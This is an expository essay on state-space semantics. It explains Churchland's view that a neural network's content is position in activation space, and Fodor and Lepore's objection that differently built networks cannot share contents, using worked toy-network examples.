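# State-space semantics and whether differently built neural networks can share contents

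## What it would mean for two neural networks to share a content

State-space semantics is a theory about what the internal states of a neural network represent. It grew out of the philosopher Paul Churchland's proposal that content is position in activation space. Two other philosophers, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, objected that on such a theory different networks could never share contents. The dispute began over brains and the small artificial networks of the 1980s and 1990s. Philosophers of mind want to know whether two people with differently wired brains can have the same thought, because we assume they can when we explain what people do by what they believe. The dispute now also interests researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained AI models produce their outputs. They want to know whether something they find inside one model will turn up, with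 the same meaning, in another.

### Units, weights and activation space

An artificial neural network consists of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another along connections. The units are arranged in layers, with input units that take in the data, output units that deliver the result, and one or more layers of hidden units in between. Every connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, a unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and usually puts the sum through a function that squeezes it into a range such as 0 to 1. For example, if a hidden unit receives 1 and 0.5 from two input units, over connections with weights of 2 and −1, the sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. A common S-shaped function, 1/(1 +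 e^−x), turns 1.5 into about 0.8, which is the unit's activation for this input.

Training sets a network's weights, starting from random values (the random initialization). Each step runs the network on an example, compares its output with the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A random number generator produces the starting weights from a number called the seed, so researchers who compare "two seeds" are usually comparing two networks of the same design that started from different random weights.

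Suppose a small network with a hidden layer of three units has learned to sort pictures. Its hidden activations are (0.8, 0.4, 0.1) for a picture of a cat, (0.7, 0.4, 0.4) for a dog, and (0.1, 0.8, 0.4) for a truck. Each triple is a point in the layer's activation space, a three-dimensional space with one axis for each unit and a point for each pattern of activity. A layer of four thousand units has a four-thousand-dimensional activation space, which nobody can picture, but the arithmetic is the same.

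Two pieces of that arithmetic matter. Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance:

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

The three differences between cat and dog are 0.1, 0 and −0.3. Their squares add up to 0.10, so the distance between the two is the square root of 0.10, or about 0.32. The same calculation puts the truck 0.86 from the cat and 0.72 from the dog, so the two animals are closer to each other than either is to the truck.

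Cosine similarity looks only at direction. It treats each point as an arrow from the origin and measures the angle between two arrows:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{|a|\,|b|}$$

where |a| is the length of the arrow. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, and −1 opposite directions. The cat and dog arrows both have length 0.9, and multiplying their activations unit by unit and adding gives 0.76, so their cosine is 0.76/0.81, or 0.94. For cat and truck it is 0.54.

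The two measures can disagree about which states are alike. A fourth picture, of a faint cat, might produce exactly half of each of the clear cat's activations, giving (0.4, 0.2, 0.05). By Euclidean distance, the faint cat is 0.45 from the clear cat, farther away than the dog. By cosine, it matches the clear cat perfectly because it points in the same direction. Whether the faint cat or the dog is more like the clear cat depends on whether the network uses the overall strength of its activity, which can't be determined from the coordinates.

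### Why no unit has a counterpart

Now suppose someone trains a second network on the same pictures and gives it four hidden units.

| Picture | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.8, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8) |
| Dog | (0.7, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6) |
| Truck | (0.1, 0.8, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |

The units of the two networks do not match one to one. The second unit of the first network responds most strongly to the truck, but no unit of the second network does, because all four of its units are nearly inactive for that picture. The first unit of the first network, which is active for both animals, roughly resembles the last two units of the second network but matches neither exactly. The distances between the pictures are nevertheless the same in both networks: 0.32 between cat and dog, 0.86 between cat and truck, and 0.72 between dog and truck.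 The cosines differ; for cat and truck, the cosine is 0.54 in the first network and 0.87 in the second. The distances can match exactly here because the numbers are invented. In trained networks they match only approximately, and experiments are needed to find out how closely.

Part of the mismatch between units is trivial, because the order of the hidden units is arbitrary. Swapping two of them along with all their connections leaves every output unchanged, so "unit 2" does not name anything that two networks could have in common. But relabelling the units would not make trained networks match. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, observes that networks of one architecture, trained on the same samples for the same task, usually end up with quite different weights, depending on the random starting weights and the order of the samples, and that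 the resulting tables of weights show no obvious similarity. Architecture can differ as well. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, ask how anyone could tell when two networks with different numbers of units and differently weighted connections represent their inputs in the same way. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) adds two sources of difference, the stimuli that a system has met and the tasks and goals of its training. Two human brains differ in all of these ways.

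### Content and vehicle

If the units don't correspond, any sameness must lie elsewhere, and philosophers use a standard distinction between content and vehicle to say where. Content is what a state represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes it as what someone says, thinks, believes or hopes. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content; in a brain, it might be the firing of some set of neurons. The English word "dog" and the German word "Hund" are different vehicles with the same content.

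In the first toy network, the pattern (0.7, 0.4, 0.4) is a vehicle. Its content is less obvious, because "furry animal seen from the side" might fit the pictures just as well as the natural guess, "dog". The corresponding vehicle in the second network is a list of four numbers, so the two networks do not share a vehicle in any simple sense, but they could still share a content.

Interpretability researchers do not always distinguish a vehicle from its content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that these researchers sometimes use the word "feature" for a part of the model, such as a unit or a direction in activation space, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The part of the model is a vehicle, and the property of the input is a content. Comparisons between models need the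 second usage, in which a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually by a direction in its activation space. Otherwise "both models have this feature" could mean either that they have similar parts or that they represent the same property, and evidence for one claim would be mistaken for evidence for the other.

Which states in a network are the vehicles is also an open question. A common assumption is that each unit is a basic vehicle, so a pattern of activity means whatever its active units mean in combination. Shea rejects this and proposes that the vehicles are clusters of nearby points in activation space. Many interpretability researchers look for directions in that space. If the vehicles are clusters or directions, two networks with no matching units might still have vehicles of the same kind.

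### Identical contents and similar ones

"The same content" can have a strict or a loose meaning. In *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) imagine that Joan believes mushrooms grow from spores and John believes they grow from seeds. Their concepts of mushrooms may not be exactly the same, but they ought to correspond somehow, or it would make no sense to say that John knows less about mushrooms than Joan does.

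Two states have identical contents if they represent exactly the same thing, and similar contents if they represent nearly the same thing. Only similarity comes in degrees. Fodor and Lepore (1999) argue in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that the two relations also differ in another way, because things are always similar in some respect, which can change from one comparison to the next, while identity needs no such qualification. Cats are like leopards in being felines, and leopards are like explosions in being dangerous, but it does not follow that cats are like explosions. Similarly, we can infer little about the contents of two networks' states from a similarity score of 0.95 unless we know which respect the score measures.

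The strict relation is especially hard to satisfy if semantic holism is true. On this view, the content of each state depends on the contents of all the others in the same system. In an example from Laakso and Cottrell, what a person means in thinking "that's a dog" depends on what the same person means in thinking "that's a lightbulb". A change in one meaning therefore changes all the rest, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) formulates the idea for the words of a language. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* describes two alternatives. Molecularism holds that a content depends on only a few others, as the meaning of "chase" might depend on "try to catch", and atomism holds that it depends on none. Both views make it easier to explain how Joan and John can disagree about seeds and spores while sharing whatever fixes the meaning of "mushroom".

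### Two kinds of axis

The word "dimension" is similarly ambiguous, and much of the later argument depends on the difference between its two senses. It can mean a neural dimension, which is an axis of activation space that stands for the activity of one unit, or a semantic dimension, which is an axis that stands for a property. Fodor and Lepore illustrate the contrast with two of Churchland's diagrams. In the first, a space of faces, an axis might stand for the width of the nose, and a face's position along it corresponds to how wide the system represents the nose as being. In the second, the axes are labeled with the names of neurons, and a position along an axis corresponds to how active that neuron is.

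The space of faces and the neural space look alike on paper, but closeness in the space of faces predicts which faces people find alike only because of the properties chosen as its axes. Fodor and Lepore note that if the weight of the face's owner replaced nose width, closeness would no longer predict this. Nobody chooses the axes of the neural space, since they come with the network.

Sometimes a neural axis also seems to be a semantic one. In the first toy network, the first unit scores 0.8 for the cat, 0.7 for the dog and 0.1 for the truck, so it could be labelled "animal". In the second network, no single unit separates the animals from the truck as cleanly, but the sum of the last two units does, at 1.3, 1.2 and 0.2. If "animal" is a semantic dimension of both networks, it lies along one axis in the first and diagonally between two axes in the second. Networks may therefore have different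 neural dimensions but share some semantic ones, or have the same number of units but share no semantic dimensions. We can't determine which semantic dimensions two networks share by counting their axes. Three pictures aren't enough either, because "smaller than a house and alive" and "has eyes" fit these scores as well as "animal" does.

### What there is to compare

A comparison of two networks can begin with their whole geometries. The representational geometry of a layer is the pattern of distances among its states for a fixed set of inputs, and by that standard the two toy networks are exactly alike. *Mind over metrics*, an essay in The Transmitter by the neuroscientist Alex Williams, distinguishes this kind of comparison from a related one, which measures how well one system's activity predicts the other's. Geometric similarity is symmetric, but prediction can succeed in one direction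 and fail in the other, as when a large network carries all the information in a small one and much else besides.

Single features can match even when the overall geometries do not. A third network with only two hidden units might put the cat at (0.9, 0.1), the dog at (0.9, 0.9) and the truck at (0.1, 0.1). Its first unit separates animals from trucks as well as anything in the other two networks. But the cat is as far from the dog as from the truck, 0.8 in each case, so the overall arrangement has changed while one feature, at least on this thin evidence, has been preserved.

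Another consideration is how later layers use a state. Shea explains that geometry affects this use because the next layer multiplies the hidden activations by fixed weights, so points that lie close together give it similar inputs. But the next layer can still bring distant points together. If an output unit is connected only to the first hidden unit of the first toy network, with a weight of 1, it receives 0.8 for the cat, 0.7 for the dog and 0.1 for the truck, which groups the cat with the dog. If it is connected only to the third hidden unit instead, it receives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which groups the dog with the truck, as a network trained to pick out noisy things might do. The hidden geometry is the same in both cases, but the rest of the network treats the dog differently.

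How we should compare two networks for shared content depends on what gives a state its content. Williams and colleagues list the main candidates: the state's relations to inputs from the environment, to the behaviour it produces, to the examples used in training, or to the other vehicles in the same network. If content comes from behaviour, we should mainly compare what later layers do with each state, whereas if it comes from inputs, we should compare what activates the state. Churchland's proposal is that content depends mainly on relations among the vehicles, which is why so much of the argument came to rest on the geometry of activation space.

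## Churchland's proposal that content is position in activation space

Churchland holds that a state of a network gets its content from its position in the network's activation space, and that a concept is a region of that space. He set out the idea in a 1986 paper, "Some Reductive Strategies in Cognitive Neurobiology", and developed it in the books *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989) and *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1995). Laakso and Cottrell (2005), in *Churchland on Connectionism*, credit the 1986 paper with making him philosophy's ambassador for connectionism, the approach that models the mind with networks of simple units. He argued mostly through examples, starting with the senses, where it is fairly clear what each axis stands for, and moving on to trained networks, where it isn't.

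### Tastes and colours

Taste is the simplest case in the 1986 paper, whose closing sections Leitl (1997) posted to a mailing list as *Paul M. Churchland end (IV)*. The tongue has four kinds of receptor (sweet, sour, salty and bitter), and four pathways carry their levels of activity to the brain. Churchland treats these levels as coordinates in a taste space, where each axis is the activity of one pathway and each point is a possible taste. A sweet taste has a high value on one axis and low values on the other three. Tastes that people find alike lie close together, so sweet tastes occupy one region and tart ones another, as Churchland shows in the *Neuroscience* chapter of a later edition of his textbook *Matter and Consciousness*.

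A space with only a few axes can contain many distinguishable positions. If people can tell apart ten levels on each of the four taste axes, the space has 10⁴ distinguishable tastes. A dog with seven kinds of smell receptor and thirty levels on each would have 30⁷ distinguishable smells, or about 22 billion. Churchland uses this figure to explain how a dog can pick out any person on the planet by smell. Both figures are upper limits, reached only if every combination of levels can occur and the brain can use the difference between neighbouring combinations.

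Colour space has three axes, one for each of three types of colour-coding cell in a visual area of the brain. The familiar colours fill a spindle-shaped region, with orange between red and yellow, and green as far as possible from red. Staring at one colour tires the cells and shifts the pattern of activity. According to the textbook, the geometry correctly predicts the after-images that people then see, including some colours outside the spindle that they have never seen before. This is probably the best evidence among the examples, because nobody built those unfamiliar colours into the space.

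In *Brainwork*, a review of the 1989 book, McCauley (1993) explains that Churchland identifies the redness of a ripe tomato with three reflectance properties of its surface, and the experience of seeing it with a pattern of activity in the brain. A position in colour space therefore has two descriptions, one in terms of cells and one in terms of surfaces. Similarly, the sweet axis of taste space corresponds to both the activity of a pathway and, roughly, the sweetness of the food. In taste, a neural dimension can also be a semantic dimension because each pathway starts from receptors with their own chemical sensitivity.

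### Faces

In the 1986 paper, Churchland suggests about twenty axes for faces, each standing for a feature such as nose length or face width. Each point represents one face, and a region contains faces that look alike, such as those of close relatives. On this account, photographs of the young and the old Einstein look similar because their points are close together. An average face lies in the middle of the space, and a distinctive one has extreme values on several axes. Five levels on each of twenty axes would give 5²⁰ positions, or about 95 trillion.

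Churchland had no direct evidence for these axes. *The Engine of Reason* draws three for simplicity, but he says there that the real space probably has at least twenty, in a passage Fodor and Lepore quote. The later textbook gives ten as an acknowledged guess. It also describes an artificial network that learned to recognise about a dozen people across different photographs. The network's input layer works like a retina, with no cells tuned to noses or jaws, so training had to produce whatever features the middle layer used. Those features may have no names in English, and they need not correspond to single units. The space with labelled axes therefore illustrates what a face-recognition system might represent, while the axes of the trained network's activation space are its units.

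### Mines and rocks

Churchland's most detailed example is a sonar network, a simplified version of one by Gorman and Sejnowski. A submarine crew needs to tell the echoes of mines from those of rocks on the harbour floor, and the two sound alike to a casual listener. The crew records fifty echoes of each kind in home waters, where it knows which object is which. A frequency analyser measures each echo's energy at thirteen frequencies, and each measurement goes to one of the network's thirteen input units. The network also has seven hidden units and two output units, which makes 13 × 7 + 7 × 2 = 105 connections. The correct output is (1, 0) for a mine and (0, 1) for a rock.

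At first the weights are small and random, and the echo from a mine might produce (0.49, 0.51). The computer raises the first weight slightly, runs the echo again and keeps the change if the output has moved closer to (1, 0). Otherwise it tries lowering the weight, and if that doesn't help either, it restores the old value. It does the same with the other 104 weights, then moves on to the other 99 echoes, and repeats the whole cycle many times. Churchland calls this the back-propagation of errors, although back-propagation strictly uses calculus to work out which way all the weights should move at once. Both procedures reduce the error in small steps.

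The hidden layer has a seven-dimensional activation space, and each echo produces one point in it. After training, mine echoes and rock echoes fall in two regions that do not overlap. New echoes also fall in the right regions, and the network classifies them almost as accurately as those in its training set, provided that set was representative. Points near the centre of a region produce a clear classification, while a point near the boundary might produce an ambiguous output such as (0.4, 0.7).

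Training corrects only the outputs, and the crew never specifies where any hidden point should go. Each output unit receives only a weighted sum of the hidden activations, so the error falls when the earlier weights move the points for mines and rocks to opposite sides of a dividing surface. For a simple example, suppose there are only two hidden units and the "mine" output unit receives 4 times the first activation minus 4 times the second. A hidden state of (0.9, 0.1) gives 3.2, which the S-shaped function turns into 0.96. A state of (0.55, 0.45), close to the dividing surface, gives 0.4, which becomes 0.60.

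### Letters and sounds

NETtalk, a network by Sejnowski and Rosenberg, converts printed English into speech sounds. This is hard because a letter's sound can vary between words, as "a" does in "save", "have" and "ball", and "c" does in "city", "cat" and "cello". Before training, the network babbled. After ten hours of training on 1,000 words, it produced clumsy but intelligible speech without being given any pronunciation rules.

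The axes are again the activities of the hidden units. Each point is the pattern of hidden activity for turning a particular letter into a particular sound, and *The Engine of Reason* plots 79 of them. The points fall into two large regions, one for vowels and one for consonants, although the training had only corrected individual sounds. McCauley mentions this division as one of Churchland's examples of a network arriving at a familiar concept. But the division may partly reflect how the designers represented each sound as a list of numbers. If they gave vowels similar lists, the outputs alone would have pushed the hidden states for vowels together.

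| Example | Axes | A point | A region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Activity of four receptor pathways | One taste | Similar tastes, such as the sweet ones |
| Colour | Activity of three types of cell | One colour | The spindle of familiar colours, or a part of it such as the reds |
| Faces | Features such as nose length | One face | Faces that look alike |
| Sonar | Activity of seven hidden units | The hidden pattern for one echo | Mines or rocks |
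| NETtalk | Activity of the hidden units | The hidden pattern for one letter-to-sound transformation | Vowels or consonants |

Churchland did not carefully distinguish axes that stand for properties from axes that stand for neurons. Fodor and Lepore noticed that his diagram of faces has properties on its axes, while his diagram of NETtalk has neurons. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, adapt a third diagram from his 1989 work, whose axes are labelled "dimension 1", "dimension 2" and "dimension 3". The choice of label matters little for taste, but it matters a lot for a hidden layer, because a hidden unit need not stand for any property that we could name.

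### Concepts as prototype regions

Churchland took the sonar network as a model for concepts in general. The network's concept of a mine is the whole region of activation space into which mine echoes fall, and the prototype is the point or small volume at its centre. Applying the concept to an echo means entering a hidden state within that region.

Two people with the same concept, then, share a way of dividing their activation spaces into regions. In a passage that McCauley quotes from the 1989 book, Churchland writes that people react to the world in similar ways "because their activation spaces are similarly partitioned", and not because their synapses match. He adds that two systems with nearly the same partitions can still learn differently from new experience, so we need to know their weights to predict how their concepts will change. By 1989 he had the outline of an answer to how differently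 wired networks could share concepts, but he lacked a way to measure whether two partitions are alike, and adopted one only in 1998.

The theory explains several features of concepts that a definition leaves out. It treats similarity as closeness in activation space, so similarity comes in degrees. Psychologists had also found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. They consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance. On Churchland's account, the state for a penguin lies farther from the centre of the bird region than the state for a robin.

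The explanation of typicality needs more care than Churchland gives it. In the two-unit example, if (0.9, 0.1) is the centre of the mine region, an exaggerated echo at (1, 0) would produce an output of 0.98, slightly higher than the prototype's 0.96. An output unit of this kind responds to a state's distance from the boundary, which differs from closeness to the centre when the state is extreme. Blog of the APA's *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026) describes a face network where this could matter, with prototypically male and female faces at the centres of attraction and exaggerated ones at the extremes. If people find the prototype more typical than the caricature, something other than output strength must explain this.

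Recognition from partial input is easier to explain. Suppose a face space has three axes that run from 0 to 1, with one person at (0.9, 0.2, 0.7) and another at (0.3, 0.8, 0.4). A scarf hides the third feature, so the system uses the middle value, 0.5. The resulting state, (0.9, 0.2, 0.5), is 0.2 from the first person and 0.85 from the second, so it still falls among the states for the first. Churchland calls this general ability vector completion. McCauley adds that the approach explains why performance usually declines gradually with minor brain damage or ageing, and why so much recall is fast, since the brain has no list of stored sentences to search.

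### What the theory was meant to replace

Churchland opposed the view, most famously defended by Fodor, that people think in sentence-like symbols with their own syntax. Stein (2014), in *The View from Vector Space*, places this view in a wider family on which the content of a mental state is its truth conditions, the circumstances in which a corresponding sentence would be true. Churchland objected that sentences capture only a small and unusual part of what we know and leave out most skills. He also argued that treating knowledge as sentences makes it hard to see what adult human knowledge has in common with that of animals and of infants who can't yet speak.

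Churchland found an alternative in the example of a galloping cat. In a space whose three axes are the angles of the hip, knee and ankle, each position of the cat's hind leg is a point, and the full stride is a closed loop. Controlling the leg means keeping its state on the loop, which doesn't require sentences.

Churchland admitted that language was harder. He suggested in 1986 that the grammatical sentences of English might all lie on one surface in a high-dimensional space, with the logical relations between them as spatial relations, but he did not know how to construct such a space. Chater (2000), in *Contrary Views*, objected that cognitive science and neuroscience had succeeded only in areas such as low-level perception and the structure of memory, and had made no progress on the everyday thought that draws on general knowledge. This is now out of date as a judgement about what networks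 can do, because large language models draw on extensive general knowledge using only patterns of activation and weights. The Blog of the APA post argues that Churchland's framework applies to them with only minor changes, although he built it around networks that see, hear and move.

Churchland had a still more radical aim, which fits awkwardly with a theory of content. In *Matter and Consciousness*, Churchland (1988) argues that science might drop belief and desire altogether, as it dropped phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning wood released. If there are no beliefs, it isn't obvious that there are any contents for two people to share. Fodor and Lepore complain that he can't decide whether similarity of content is real or meaning is a mistake, and they criticize only the first position.

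Fodor and Lepore also deny that the geometry was new. The psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues had used semantic spaces decades earlier, asking people to rate words on scales such as good to bad and treating the ratings as coordinates. According to Fodor and Lepore, most psychologists who used such spaces eventually decided that they didn't help answer any question. They add that the traditional theory of concepts as bundles of features is a special case of Churchland's, in which every axis has only two values, such as winged or not winged. Their criticism seems right about the face space. But Osgood's group chose its scales, whereas nobody chose what the hidden units of the sonar network would respond to. The trained networks therefore do contribute something new, but only where the axes are neural, and nobody knows in advance what those axes mean.

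### Why the theory is holistic

Prinz (2005), in *Empiricism and State Space Semantics*, calls the theory holistic, prototype-based and neurally reductionist. The holism depends partly on what the axes are. If they stand for properties, a face's coordinates give the length of its nose and the width of its mouth, and would do so even if the system had no states for other faces. If the axes are hidden units, the coordinates have no content on their own. A hidden state counts as a mine state only because of its position relative to the states for other mines and for rocks, so its content depends on theirs.

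Training makes each point's position depend even more on the others. If the crew retrains the sonar network to recognise shipwrecks as well, the computer has to adjust the same 91 weights between the input and hidden layers that determine where mines and rocks fall in activation space. Learning about wrecks will therefore usually shift every other point too. On a strict reading of Churchland's proposal, the network's concept of a mine has changed. He can reply that it has changed very little, which is why he needs similarity of content for most of the purposes for which others use identity of content.

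### What gives the axes their meaning

The theory leaves open why a region has one content rather than another. In the sonar case, the mine region seems to mean "mine" because the crew recorded echoes from mines and labelled them as mines. If a birdwatcher analysed the songs of two species and happened to get the same hundred lists of thirteen numbers, the same training from the same starting weights would produce the same points and regions, but the network would sort birds. Something outside the geometry must therefore determine what the regions mean.

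Fodor and Lepore also ask which properties the axes should stand for. We could place the typical apple near red in a space of colours, or typical red near the apple in a space of fruits. Someone has to say which arrangement is right, because a space records how alike two concepts are only in the respects that its axes stand for. Fodor and Lepore suspect that Churchland did not worry about this because he tacitly assumed that all the basic axes are sensory. That assumption works well for the taste space, but for concepts in general it amounts to a strong form of empiricism, on which every concept reduces to sensory properties. Fodor and Lepore find this deeply implausible. Prinz thinks it is more workable than either side supposed, but also that it creates new difficulties for the theory.

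The axes can't get their meaning the way the points do, either. If a state means dog because of its position along axes such as furriness, then the furriness axis needs a content of its own. Placing furriness in a further space only moves the problem to the axes of that space. An obvious solution is that an axis means furriness, or redness, because furry or red things cause activity along it, and Fodor and Lepore think Churchland came to accept something like this. But they ask why, if causal contact with red things is enough to make an axis mean red, causal contact with dogs shouldn't be enough to make a state mean dog, wherever it lies in the space.

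## Fodor and Lepore's objection that different networks could never share contents

Fodor and Lepore's doubts about the axes were part of a larger argument in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), which examines several theories, including Churchland's, on which the content of a thought depends on the thinker's other thoughts. They argued that if any such theory is true, two people might never think the same thing. They also argued that Churchland could not avoid this problem by saying that people's thoughts are merely similar, because he could not explain similarity of content without relying on identity of content.

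According to Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, Fodor rejected holism because he thought that it threatened the laws of psychology and that it led to relativism, which he found deeply offensive. Thirsty people who believe that a glass contains water tend to drink from it, for example, but this psychological generalization covers more than one person only if different people can share that belief. Prinz, who is more sympathetic to Churchland, also requires a theory of concepts to explain how different people can share them.

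In the book's general argument, which Goldstone and Rogosky quote, a property is holistic if nothing can have it unless many other things have it too. Suppose that sharing a content with one of John's thoughts is holistic. Joan's thought about red can then have the same content as John's only if many of her other thoughts also match thoughts of his. But Joan knows many things that John doesn't, so perhaps none of her thoughts matches any of his, and at most one of the two people ever thinks about red. Goldstone and Rogosky add that the result is even worse for one person at two different times, since people learn things every day.

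This argument depends on how many shared beliefs count as "many". Joan and John disagree about mushrooms, but they presumably agree that snow is cold, that dogs have legs, and on thousands of other ordinary beliefs, which might be enough. To reach their conclusion, Fodor and Lepore need a reason to think that no limited number of shared beliefs is enough. They found one in the work of the philosopher W. V. Quine.

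### Truths of meaning and truths of fact

Philosophers call a sentence analytic if it is true only because of what its words mean, as "all bachelors are unmarried" seems to be. They call it synthetic if its truth also depends on how the world is, as with "some bachelors own cats". If this distinction is sound, it gives a simple test for shared concepts. Joan and John share the concept of a bachelor if they both accept the analytic sentences about bachelors, even if they disagree about everything else.

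Quine attacked the analytic-synthetic distinction in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). To explain why "all bachelors are unmarried" is analytic, we have to say that "bachelor" means the same as "unmarried man". Quine could find no account of sameness of meaning that didn't rely on analyticity or on something equally obscure. Fonseca's study of the dispute between Churchland and his critics, *De uma semântica conceptual para uma neurosemântica*, treats this lack of a criterion for identity of meaning as the starting point of Fodor and Lepore's case. Without the distinction, nothing separates the beliefs a person must hold to have a concept from those they just happen to hold. A philosopher who makes content depend on some beliefs will then find it hard to deny that it depends on all of them.

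Many philosophers still defend some version of the distinction, and for them much of the problem goes away. Fodor rejected it and avoided the problem through a causal version of atomism, on which the concept of a dog gets its content from a connection to dogs.

Block lists three responses from holists. They can replace "same meaning" with degrees of similarity, split content into two factors, or accept that there is no real difference between changing one's beliefs and changing one's meanings. Churchland chose similarity and, unusually, offered a way to measure it.

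### The argument of 1992

Fodor and Lepore's case against this measure comes down to six steps:

1. Two people's concepts are similar in content only if they occupy nearby positions in the same space.
2. Two people have the same space only if their spaces have the same dimensions.
3. Each dimension stands for a property, so two people have the same dimension only if it has the same content for both of them.
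4. So two people can have similar concepts only if some of their contents are identical.
5. Churchland offered similarity of content as a replacement for identity of content.
6. So the replacement presupposes the thing that it was meant to replace.

In Fonseca's example, George W. Bush and Nelson Mandela lie close together on a dimension for being a president and far apart on one for being a diplomat. Suppose Joan and John both give Mandela a value of 0.9 on some dimension. They agree about him only if the dimension is the same for both, which it isn't if Joan's stands for being a president and John's for being a boxer.

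The argument is valid, but its conclusion is weaker than the claim that content similarity is impossible. All of Joan's concepts lie in one space with one set of dimensions, so Churchland can say without circularity that her concept of a cat is closer to her concept of a dog than to her concept of a truck. To compare concepts between two people, he needs only the dimensions to be identical, and a few dozen dimensions might be enough for many thousands of concepts. This requirement is a problem for him only if he can't explain what makes dimensions identical without appealing again to positions in a space.

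He could also deny that similar concepts must lie in the same space. He eventually did, but that was not his view in 1992. According to Calvo Garzon's *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* (1999), in the original theory a concept's content depended on its absolute position, measured along dimensions that had contents of their own.

Calvo Garzon also restates the objection for neural networks, where an activation pattern in one has no obvious counterpart in another. He stresses that Fodor and Lepore deny that two real individuals would ever meet the conditions for sharing a concept, not that someone could define a measure of similarity. They accept that identical networks would have identical contents, but add that this condition "will never be satisfied in practice". The passage is about theories that treat beliefs as a web, but Calvo Garzon thinks it applies equally to Churchland.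 Two brains will surely never meet the condition, but two artificial networks can meet it trivially, because anyone can copy a network's weights onto a second computer, so the interesting cases are networks that learned separately.

### Three questions about dimensions

If content depends on the dimensions of the state space, Churchland has to say which dimensions there are, what gives them their own content, and how to compare people whose spaces have different dimensions. Fodor and Lepore argue that he inherited all three problems from older theories of meaning.

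The choice of dimensions is a problem even for concepts with good definitions. Fodor and Lepore give the example of "mother" and "parent". We can define a mother as a female parent, or a parent as a mother or a father. Both definitions are about as analytic as sentences get, so we would still have to choose between them even if Quine were wrong to reject the analytic-synthetic distinction.

The choice matters because a space shows how concepts relate to its dimensions, but not how the dimensions relate to one another. The more dimensions a theory treats as basic, the less it explains. In the extreme case every concept has its own dimension, so the concept of a dog has a value of 1 on the dog dimension and 0 on all the others. Any two concepts are then √2 apart, and the space represents dogs as no more similar to cats than to tractors.

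How a dimension gets its content is a separate problem. On Fodor and Lepore's reading, giving dogs a high value for furriness makes the inference from "dog" to "furry" part of the concept of a dog. It would then be circular for furriness to get its own content from its connection to dogs. When Churchland appealed to causes to explain the content of the dimensions, Fodor and Lepore asked why causes couldn't explain the content of every concept. Churchland could answer that a causal account might work for redness but fail for unicorns, which have never caused anything. The problem doesn't depend on the analytic/synthetic distinction, because even if some sentences are true by meaning alone, something still has to give the basic terms their meanings.

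A problem arises when two people's state spaces have different dimensions. In Fodor and Lepore's example, one person believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. Only the first person's space has a dimension for closeness to Guadalajara, but they otherwise think of Nebraska in exactly the same way. The problem is to say how similar their concepts of Nebraska are.

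Suppose that the person who has never heard of Guadalajara places Nebraska at (0.3, 0.8), on dimensions for size and flatness, and the other places it at (0.3, 0.8, 0.4). The distance between a point with two coordinates and a point with three is undefined. If we drop the extra dimension, the distance is 0. If we instead fill in the missing coordinate, the distance is 0.4 using zero, or 0.1 using the midpoint, 0.5. The distance formula doesn't determine which of these to do. If some beliefs about Nebraska were part of the meaning of the word and the rest were just information about the place, we could justify dropping the Guadalajara dimension. Without this analytic/synthetic distinction, we have no principled reason to drop or keep it.

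Two people's spaces could differ in many dimensions, so the objection stands even if one dimension among many makes little difference. Guadalajara is only one of countless places that somebody could relate to Nebraska, and the same is true of every other concept. In Fonseca's version of the problem, a vet knows far more about dogs than most owners do, so the vet's space has many dimensions that an owner's lacks.

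People can also have the same dimensions and weight them differently. In another of Fodor and Lepore's examples, two people agree that being well read matters, but one thinks it matters for philosophers and not for engineers, and the other thinks the reverse. Fodor and Lepore see no principle that would determine how far apart the two people's concepts are.

### The empiricist way out

Fodor and Lepore themselves pointed out a way around this objection. If every dimension stands for a simple sensory property, such as redness or loudness, then the senses determine the dimensions, and contact with the world gives them their content. Two people would then share a space if their sense organs were the same. Facts about Guadalajara would get no dimension of their own, because they are not sensory properties.

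This solution requires the strong empiricism of Locke and Hume, which Fonseca presents as a dilemma for Churchland. If Churchland accepts this empiricism, his theory depends on a view that almost everyone, including Churchland, considers false. If he rejects it, he must again explain when two dimensions have the same content. Fodor and Lepore also considered a variant in which the dimensions stand only for physical quantities, such as the strength of a stimulus or the activity of a neuron. They objected that this would no longer be a theory of meaning, because it would classify mental states by their causes instead of their contents.

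*Empiricism and Vehicles of Thought* distinguishes four versions of empiricism. The strongest is that all thoughts consist entirely of perceptual representations. The other three limit this to some thoughts, or to parts of thoughts. These weaker versions are much easier to believe, but Churchland would need the strongest one, at least for every concept that he wants people to share. A single dimension for something non-sensory, such as being married, is enough to bring back the question of when two people have the same dimension.

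Prinz, who argues that empiricism is workable, accepts the strongest version of this objection. In *Empiricism and State Space Semantics*, he judges that Churchland has met some of Fodor and Lepore's objections but not others, and that both sides declared victory too early.

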